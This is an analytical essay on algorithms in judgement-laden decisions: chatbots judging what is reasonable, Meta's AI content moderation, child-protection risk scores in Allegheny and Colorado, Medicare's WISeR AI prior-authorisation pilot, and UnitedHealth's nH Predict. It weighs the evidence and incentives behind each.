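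### Chatbots and what people find reasonable

Courts often decide whether someone acted reasonably, usually without an exact rule. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 26 language models and 500 people. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, such as how many weeks late a building project could be, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal.

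The models' answers broadly tracked those of the people who said what amounts were reasonable. The researchers found no significant difference for late building projects or for how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them. But the overall pattern of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and some medians differed widely.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
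| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for this. They also write that no average was wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 10 days and 90. The models may have been recalling a legal time limit instead of judging what is reasonable, since American immigration law generally allows 90 days to carry out a deportation order.

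The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. On how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, the answer from nearly every model was 24 hours, while people's answers varied. The models' answers replaced a flexible standard with a fixed rule, even though a tenant with a burst pipe and a tenant with a newborn baby might reasonably expect different amounts of notice.

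The test was crude, because the questions gave no such details and the models had to reply with a number and no reasoning. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Current models given the full facts might vary their answers more sensibly.

### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

What most people would say about a case is a factual question that a survey can answer, and it is different from the question of what ought to happen. The two are easy to confuse when nearly everyone agrees, because a good prediction of people's answers will then usually match the answer a sensible person would reach.

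When moderators disagree, software that predicts the majority's view can produce different results from the moderators themselves. Suppose a platform has 1,000 similar posts, and 60% of its moderators would remove any one of them. If the platform assigns each post to a random moderator, about 600 will come down. The software will remove all 1,000. It matches the majority's view every time, but removes about 400 more posts than the moderators would have. If only 40% of moderators favoured removal, the same software would remove none.

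Always following the majority eliminates the inconsistency between moderators, but it also means that the minority's view never decides the outcome, even when 40% of moderators hold it. Software could avoid this by removing a random 60% of the posts, which would match the moderators' overall removal rate, but choosing at random is not exercising judgement.

Someone also has to choose whose views to predict. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgements of violations to vary between groups, cultures and periods. Most people on a panel targeted by a slur may judge it differently from most people on a panel who have never heard it. Measuring how accurately a model predicts either panel's judgements can't show which panel the platform should have asked.

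Sometimes applying a rule requires little more than predicting people's views. If the members of a forum ban obscene language for their own comfort, what most of them find obscene is close to what the rule means. But the majority's opinion is a poor guide if the rule is supposed to protect people from the majority. On a forum where most members despise a religious group, software could correctly predict that they wouldn't find a comment about that group hateful, and leave it up.

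People can also change their minds when they hear a good reason. A moderator may intend to delete a post containing a slur until a colleague points out that the author is quoting abuse she received. Software trained on the answers of people who missed this would delete the post. Balagopalan and colleagues propose collecting judgements under better conditions than those in everyday practice, with safeguards against bias. That should improve the labels, but someone has to decide which conditions are better and which judgements count as biased.

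### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing much of its rule enforcement to language models. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI did half of the company's content review. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta plans for AI to do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year.

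In March, Meta (2026) wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps the company apply it more consistently. Its staff write the policies, train and test the models, and still make the most complex decisions. For routine posts, then, people exercise judgement when they write the rule, and software finds the violations. The labelling experiment is a reason to doubt that these steps are so separate, since people given a written rule still used judgement to apply it.

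According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the training data for Meta's models included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These are a better source than lists of features because they are normative judgements about posts that someone thought worth disputing. But they leave out everyone who was wrongly punished and never appealed, which is another case of selective labels.

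#### How often the removals are right

By the end of June 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people look again at a sample of removed posts and label each as a violation or not. Sometimes two people check the same post and a third settles any disagreement. The figures therefore depend on the judgement of Meta's own reviewers, and they don't count violations that stay up.

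Meta also reports, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes less will also wrongly remove less, so this percentage can fall without any improvement in judgement. Human moderators make many mistakes, but they don't usually all start making the same one at once, as software can. Meta's report mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

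*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as finding that its newer models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and catch 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would wrongly remove 87 posts and correctly remove 990, raising the share of correct removals from 90% to about 92%. The improvement is modest, but at Meta's scale it would spare many people from having posts wrongly removed.

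Meta employees gave The Guardian a much less favourable account, which Dupré summarises. They described moderation as a mess, with some teams down to half their former size and software that misses nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose 80 of every 100 mistakes used to be in English and 20 in other languages. If the models cut the English mistakes to 64 but raised the others to 23, the total would fall by 13% even though users who post in other languages would be worse off. Meta could settle this by publishing the figures for each language.

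*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These counts don't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules, and some of the increase may come from more people reporting their cases to the group.

#### Appeals

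Appeals matter more for a disabled account than for a single post, because the user can lose years of photographs or a business's customers. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal is often through more AI, which may make the same mistakes as the first model. If software decides the appeals, Meta will also collect fewer of the human decisions it used to train its models.

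## Child protection: a score for one outcome and a duty to a family

A user whose account Meta disables finds out straight away and can try to appeal. Parents reported to a child protection hotline may not find out until an investigator comes to the door. By then the agency has decided to investigate without hearing from them.

Under Pennsylvania law, reports of abuse, such as a beating or a sexual assault, always lead to an investigation. The rest mostly allege neglect, and county staff decide whether to investigate. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) lists poor supervision, unsanitary homes, truancy and parents' drug use among the usual complaints, and notes that some of them reflect poverty rather than abuse. The hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021).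 The county can't investigate them all, and it accepts that an investigation burdens a family.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Call screeners, who assess these reports, have long been able to look up a family in the county's databases. But there are hundreds of facts to look up, and until 2016 the county gave little guidance on how to use them. In August of that year it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the fullest recent account of the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built.

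For each child in the household, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court cases, time in jail, contact with other county services and the child's birth record. It doesn't use race. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest in the household.

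The score is a ranking, not a percentage. In a similar tool in Colorado, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal from home, but a score of 15 meant only 14%. About six out of seven children with a score of 15 would therefore stay at home, even though the score sounds alarming.

If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "high-risk" notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate, but staff can do so without special approval. Scores between these ranges have no default. The county's Department of Human Services reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors regularly override the defaults. The investigators who later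 visit the family don't see the score.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The county wants to know whether a child is in danger, but its records don't show this for most children because much abuse and neglect happens where no official sees it. The records do show removals, so the tool predicts those. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in hospital software that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of the patient's need, which led to worse decisions about Black patients.

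A tool can accurately predict which children will be removed from their homes and still be poor at predicting which children are harmed. Suppose a county gets reports on 1,000 children. Half are from families that officials know well, because the parents have used public clinics or been in court, and half are from families that officials hardly know. Harm is equally common in both groups, but officials are more likely to discover it in the families they know.

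| | Well-known families | Little-known families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported children | 500 | 500 |
| Children suffering serious harm | 50 | 50 |
| Harmed children removed | 30 | 10 |
| Other children removed | 10 | 0 |
| Share of all children removed | 8% | 2% |

A tool trained on these removals would correctly give children in the first group four times the risk of removal of those in the second. If it couldn't distinguish between children within each group, and the county could investigate only 500 children, investigators would visit the first group and miss all 50 harmed children in the second. The county's records would show that the tool had found 40 of the 50 children who went into care, or 80%, but not that it had found only half of the harmed children.

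Real records may well be lopsided in this way. In an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, critics objected that the Allegheny data come mostly from poor people. A parent who gets drug treatment through a public programme leaves a record with the county, while one who pays a private clinic may not. Earlier reports also count, so a spiteful neighbour's unsubstantiated complaint might still raise the family's score when somebody next calls. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that such tools incorporate past over-surveillance of families. Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, a study of 121 American counties, found that risk tools reduced confirmed cases among Black and Hispanic children but increased them among poorer children.

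The score still has some value. Rittenhouse and colleagues point to evidence that poverty itself causes some maltreatment. If it does, a tool that gave poor families no higher scores would miss real danger. In Colorado, children with higher scores also had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with abuse and neglect, even though the tool's developers had no access to those records. Removal therefore seems to be a useful but imperfect proxy for maltreatment.

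Even a perfect forecast of harm would not show whether an investigation would help. In the Colorado county, 30% of the children with the highest score had an investigation in the previous year. Another investigation might do little for them, and more for a child with a score of 8 whose mother has just moved in with a violent man.

### Staff who saw the wrong score

For part of the Allegheny tool's first two years, a fault turned some inputs into zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether screeners followed the tool blindly. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores on the screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which staff had a real choice, from before and after the tool's introduction.

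Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using it, but among reports whose correct score put them in the high-risk group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also often departed from wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. Screeners were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They sent 57% of the reports that the system wrongly labelled high-risk for investigation, compared with 66% of all reports with that label.

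These results are encouraging, but the study mainly tests whether screeners can make up for a computing fault. It counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have shown, and the screeners could still see in the database the true family history that the tool had lost. The study is weaker evidence of whether they notice when a correctly calculated score is misleading.

The skill may also fade as staff change, since these screeners had learned to do the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than colleagues who had worked before the tool arrived. If newer staff rely on the score because they can't assess a family's file without it, the county will have less protection against the next fault.

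### Two readings of the racial gap

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with those the Allegheny tool would have made alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis. The new figures are in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
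| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the simulation, using the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which could by itself widen the gap between their investigation rates. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate would also have been higher, at 1.36 compared with 1.16 when staff used the tool.

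The comparison of accuracy was much less stable. In the original data, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data can show which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it scores staff on how well they predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict, which isn't what the staff are trying to do.

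Rittenhouse and colleagues view the tool's effect on racial disparities more favourably. They compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after its introduction. Beforehand, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, or nearly a third. Among the highest-risk reports it shrank by 6 points, apparently because the default made staff more consistent. The overall gap widened again in later years, though the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted. The racial gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, but that estimate is less certain.

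Staff also missed fewer children by one measure. The share of reports that staff turned down and that were followed by the child's removal from home within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This measure shares the tool's weakness, because it counts a decision to turn down a report as correct when the child was abused but nobody discovered it.

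Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the simulation of the tool alone as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair point about whether the county was right to adopt it, but anyone thinking of replacing the staff needs that comparison, and it counts against replacement. The two findings are compatible, because a tool can narrow the racial gap when staff use it and widen the gap if it replaces them. The two teams do disagree about how much the tool helped in practice. Stapleton and colleagues' before-and-after figures show hardly any change, but they cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports.

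The county's own evaluations are less decisive than either study. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found no significant change in how consistently screeners treated children of different races or ages, but by its own account it probably had too few cases to detect one. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the evaluation also found that staff became more accurate at choosing whom to investigate, though part of this gain disappeared over time, and slightly worse at choosing whom to leave alone.

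The tool's second version led staff to investigate many more high-risk children, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). The share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by eight percentage points, which could mean that staff made more needless visits. But the share also fell for abuse reports, which staff must investigate whatever the score, so other policy changes probably caused part of the drop.

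### A randomised trial in Colorado

Before-and-after studies can't fully separate a tool's effect from other changes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For only a random half of households, they could see a score from a tool built by the Allegheny developers. The tool had no high-risk default and didn't take the current allegation into account.

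Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which is the trial's main strength, because child protection staff don't create those records. Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six signs improved, though none was significant at the 5% level by itself.

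So the trial is good but not overwhelming evidence that the tool protected children. The researchers had not planned to test for its most dramatic result, a 60% fall in the number of children with extreme levels of harm. They also dropped 544 children between drafts, for the sensible reason that the teams discussing them never looked at the tool.

Teams that saw a score chose different children to investigate, although they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% otherwise. The children whom teams with a score left alone also came to less harm. The meeting notes offer a possible explanation, because teams with a score talked more about who had custody, the other children in the home and what had changed recently. Perhaps they did not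 have to piece together the family's history and so had more time for the new allegation, which the tool did not take into account.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had decided whom to investigate, by choosing the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the records didn't show this, they made assumptions that favoured the tool. Staff with the tool still did slightly better at preventing harm, although the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it, with no sign that this would have protected them better.

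### What staff know and what they miss

Screeners say the tool lacks context, and in an obvious sense it does. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a researcher sitting beside a social worker who was deciding what to do about a report on the parents of a one-year-old. A relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine and a child left alone, and the records showed past drug problems. But someone had visited and found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and a father with a job. The father had said he was using drugs again. A score based on old records would reflect the parents' history but not the state of the house or the father's admission.

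Staff can also ask why someone is calling. A father in a custody dispute has a reason to exaggerate, and a grandmother may play down what she has seen because she fears losing contact with the child. They can also consider whether the family needs an investigation. If the complaint is that the children are cold because the heating has been cut off, paying the bill may protect them better. In the Colorado county, some families that aren't investigated get a visit offering voluntary help.

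Staff judgements and the tool's scores differ partly because they cover different periods. Screeners told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they concentrate on the child's age and the allegation to judge whether the child is likely to be safe. The tool's score is a prediction about the next two years. A toddler alone in a flat tonight may therefore have a low score, while a teenager with a long family history may have a high score but be safe this week.

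But "the tool lacks context" is true in every case, so staff can use it to dismiss any score they dislike. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or low ones. When a score contradicted their decision, they said that the tool relied too much on history or lacked context, and they seldom changed their minds. Meehl would have asked how often they were right. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did. Screeners in Allegheny County can't easily find out whether they do better, because they don't normally learn what happened to the families they assessed.

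Staff do miss children in danger. Grimon and Mills calculate from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. In their own trial, they looked at children who had the highest possible score but whom teams decided not to investigate. These children's later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. In Kentucky, dozens of children died or nearly died after officials had turned down earlier reports about them, according to Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (November 2026). Officials turned down thousands of reports, so that count doesn't show how often they are wrong, but it does show that a child can die after a false negative.

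### What the agency owes the parents

Even an investigation that finds nothing involves questioning the children and looking through the home, under the threat of removal, so the law requires more than a high risk to justify one. In Colorado, staff should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation, even if true, would not legally be abuse or neglect. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the score is 1. A specific allegation also gives the parents a reason they can dispute, which a score alone does not.

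One objection is that a child's safety matters more than a parent's right to such a reason, and there is evidence that investigations protect children. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below the score at which an investigation becomes the default. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the default, so it probably explains any difference in what happens to them. Children just above that score had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the following two months, but the investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail. Most people would accept some intrusion on parents to spare children injuries. A forecast of removals can't settle how much intrusion to accept, or whether jailing a parent harms or benefits the child.

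### Where agencies use such tools

Twenty-six American states had considered predictive tools for child welfare by 2021, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. Allegheny County has kept its tool through several revisions, and in 2026 its Department of Human Services still had a web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describing the tool and its evaluations. When the trial ended, the Colorado county made its tool available for every report, and other agencies have since adopted it.

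Oregon stopped using its own tool in 2022 over concerns that it would affect Black families disproportionately. California gave up a planned tool the same year. According to NCCPR (2022), a campaign group that opposes these tools, California had concluded that the tool missed real threats to children's safety and risked worsening racial bias.

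## Approving medical treatment: who sets the aim of the system

In a pilot programme that began in January 2026, private companies use AI to review doctors' requests for certain procedures under Medicare. The companies earn money only when they refuse a request, whereas child protection staff don't earn more by investigating a family.

The programme is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives a figure of about 207,500 patients affected in the first year. These patients are in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service and has seldom required doctors to get approval first. This requirement, called prior authorisation, is common among private insurers, including those that sell Medicare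 Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare.

### How a request moves through review

Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* lists 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds and an operation to clean out arthritic knees. Some articles give a total of 15, which includes two services that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, postponed. CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or overuse, and left out emergency care.

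GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from the office that audits the government for Congress, describes three options for a doctor. The doctor can send a request to the company for that state, or send it to Medicare's regional contractor, which passes it on. Or the doctor can treat the patient without asking and send in the bill, which the company reviews before Medicare pays.

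Software may approve a request without human involvement, but it may not refuse one. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. Patients and doctors can formally appeal only when Medicare has refused to pay a bill, so the doctor must first provide the treatment, after warning the patient that Medicare probably won't cover it. A patient who can't risk that bill has to rely on the doctor resubmitting the request.

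### What "medically necessary" leaves open

CMS says that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, because the companies apply existing rules about which treatments are medically necessary. Deciding whether a treatment is necessary is partly a matter of prediction, for example whether an injection will relieve a patient's pain and for how long. Records of earlier patients can help with this prediction, but they don't show how patients who were denied the treatment would have done with it.

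The other part is deciding how much relief is enough. CMS defines low-value care as care with little or no clinical benefit, or with risks greater than its benefits. Suppose software correctly predicts that an injection has a 40% chance of halving a patient's pain for three months. A more accurate prediction won't show whether that counts as "little" benefit. Someone who can't stand long enough to cook may think it is plenty, while a taxpayer may disagree.

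Cost affects who gets treated under Medicare, because CMS chose which procedures to review partly by looking for wasteful spending. Medicare's rules don't, however, set a dollar value on three months with less pain.

Coverage sometimes requires that a cheaper or gentler treatment has already failed, so patients have to wait. UTHealth Houston's *Texas Medicare WISeR Program* tells doctors to record what the patient tried, when, and why it wasn't enough. This is a sensible way to avoid needless procedures, since some back pain gets better without them. If a rule requires six weeks of physiotherapy, software can check the notes for it, probably very accurately. But deciding whether the rule should require three weeks instead means deciding how much pain a patient should put up with to save money and avoid a small medical risk.

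### How the payment treats two kinds of error

Medicare normally pays its regional contractors the cost of reviewing claims. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the companies in the programme instead get a share of the average price of each procedure they refuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records on the programme, says the share is up to 20% of the savings.

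Suppose a company reviews 1,000 requests for a procedure that costs $1,000, and 200 of them don't meet the rules. The company earns $200 for each refusal that stands. The table compares a system that makes no mistakes with two that each make 60.

| | No errors | 60 wrong refusals | 60 wrong approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Requests refused | 200 | 260 | 140 |
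| Company's pay if every refusal stands | $40,000 | $52,000 | $28,000 |

The two faulty systems are equally accurate, but the one that wrongly refuses people earns nearly twice as much as the other. The more serious problem is that it also earns more than the perfect system, so a company that improved its software until it never wrongly refused anyone would earn $12,000 less.

CMS has tried to prevent this. A company gets nothing for a refusal that it later reverses or that is overturned on appeal, and it must pay for reviewing resubmitted requests. CMS also audits decisions and cuts the pay of companies with poor quality scores. But according to records EFF obtained, a low score cuts pay by only 5–10%. With a 10% cut, a company using the system with 60 wrong refusals would still earn more than one using the perfect system if at least 23 of those refusals were never reversed, ignoring the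 cost of extra reviews. CMS can also end a contract for poor performance, and that threat is probably a better deterrent.

How a company is paid can affect the mistakes its software makes, even if nobody designs the software to refuse people wrongly. The company decides how confident the software must be before it approves a request, and how much to spend on finding and fixing each kind of mistake. The maker of the eye-screening program IDx-DR accepts liability for missed cases, so it has a reason to be cautious about missing disease. A WISeR company has a reason to look harder for wrong approvals than for wrong refusals.

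The old arrangement had the opposite bias. A doctor paid by Medicare for each procedure earns more by doing more of them, so the third column of the table would suit that doctor best. WISeR leaves that incentive in place and adds one to refuse treatment. There's no particular reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### The case for checking

CMS cites estimates that waste makes up about 25% of American health spending and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that some providers bill for expensive skin substitutes or implants that may not help the patient. A 2019 study cited in the request for applications linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

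Medicare has also used prior authorisation before, on a small scale. After it introduced the requirement for some outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, its half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. This is weak evidence that prior authorisation prevents unnecessary treatment, since refusing necessary treatment also saves money. A trial with routine ambulance journeys is more convincing, because evaluators checked what happened to patients and found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But those measures would miss somebody who stays at home with a bad back, and much of WISeR concerns treatment for pain.

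There is a good argument for checking these procedures before Medicare pays, but it doesn't show that the checker should earn a share of the payments it refuses.

### The first year

Approval rates have varied widely. PYMNTS reports that about 62% of requests in Texas get approval on the first submission and 84% after a physician's review. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved over 92% of requests in 2024. In Washington, the contractor Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Virtix and one other company refused over 20,000 requests.

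Texas and Washington may differ in their mix of procedures, and some early refusals probably reflected missing paperwork. But for both companies to be right, Washington's doctors would have to be ordering unnecessary treatment, or documenting it badly, at about three times the rate of doctors in Texas. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes a letter of March 17 in which CMS told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

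Three other companies got warning letters in the first three months. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting up to 23 days for a decision letter. Arizona's had sent no decision letters. A rushed system can also err in the patient's favour. Ohio's contractor told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was.

Cantwell, a Democratic senator who opposes the programme, published figures from hospitals in Washington State. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take up to three days were taking 15 to 20, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. A survey of 16 hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. The hospitals have an interest in the outcome too, but the letters from CMS make long delays plausible.

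Much of the delay came from broken web portals and missing tracking numbers rather than the AI's decisions. The company in Texas says it issues most of its approvals on the day of the request, and Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* is fairly positive about the new system. Delay may therefore shrink as the companies fix their software, but those fixes won't change the payment formula.

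The delays have harmed patients as well as inconvenienced them. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who learned only at the clinic that his usual injection now needed approval. He spent ten hours on the road for two visits. Cantwell's report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman who couldn't drive or leave the house because of back pain. The company refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, over seven weeks after the first request. He can walk again, but he had cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. The company earns nothing from a refusal that it reverses, but it doesn't have to compensate Edgerly for the delay.

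#### How many refusals are wrong

The number of refusals reversed on appeal would give some idea of how often the system is wrong, and members of Congress asked CMS for the figures in a June letter (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). For now, the best guide is Medicare Advantage. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* reports that patients or doctors appealed about 12% of its refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all refusals. Government inspectors who examined refusals directly found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules.

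Still, an appeal system may do little to reduce a company's income. If people contest 12 of every 100 refusals and win 10 of those appeals, the other 90 refusals stand, and under WISeR's formula the company would earn money on them unless an audit prevented it.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and the temporary law that funds it expires on December 11, 2026. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services that CMS might add.

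### Whether AI alone refused Keith Magnuson

Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old former rock climber in Seattle for whom even unloading the dishwasher is painful. His doctors requested a spinal injection as part of a procedure on his back. They were refused three times, despite sending more documents after the first refusal. Magnuson said "It's a bot?" when he found out about the AI after the third refusal.

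Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* states that its AI can only approve requests and that a physician reviews every refusal. If Virtix followed that rule, a physician looked at Magnuson's file each time a request was refused. The public record doesn't show whether that happened, or how long any review took.

Magnuson's complaint still has some merit. If the software had approved his request, no physician at Virtix would have needed to see it. Because it didn't, the request went to a physician who could tell from receiving it that the software had not approved it, and whose employer would earn money if a refusal stood. The physician had the formal authority to refuse, but how much of the real authority lay with the software depends on how often physicians disagree with it.

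In Texas, physician reviewers seem to disagree with the initial decision quite often. Of every 100 requests, 38 are not approved at first, and 22 of those are approved after a physician's review. Some of the 22 may have succeeded because the doctor sent better documents, but the company's reviewers don't seem to simply sign whatever they are given.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage insurers began using such software earlier. UnitedHealth, the largest of them, has used nH Predict, a program that compares a patient leaving hospital with records of earlier patients and estimates how many days of nursing or rehabilitation the patient will need.

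In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company relied on these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary, and that the tool has an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to planning care. The 90% figure is the share of contested refusals that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients contest a refusal. Because so few refusals are contested, the figure is a poor estimate of how often the tool is wrong, as with the appeal figures above.

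A better criticism is of how the company used the prediction, which may have been reasonable. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict estimated. Suppose the software correctly predicts that similar patients stay 17 days on average. Some of them will need 12 days and others 25, so using the average as a limit cuts off those who recover slowly. The company chose to use it that way, and a more accurate average wouldn't help these patients.

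In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. These depend partly on policy documents in which UnitedHealth told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling didn't decide whether UnitedHealth broke that promise or whether nH Predict is accurate.

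### What a clinician's signature achieves

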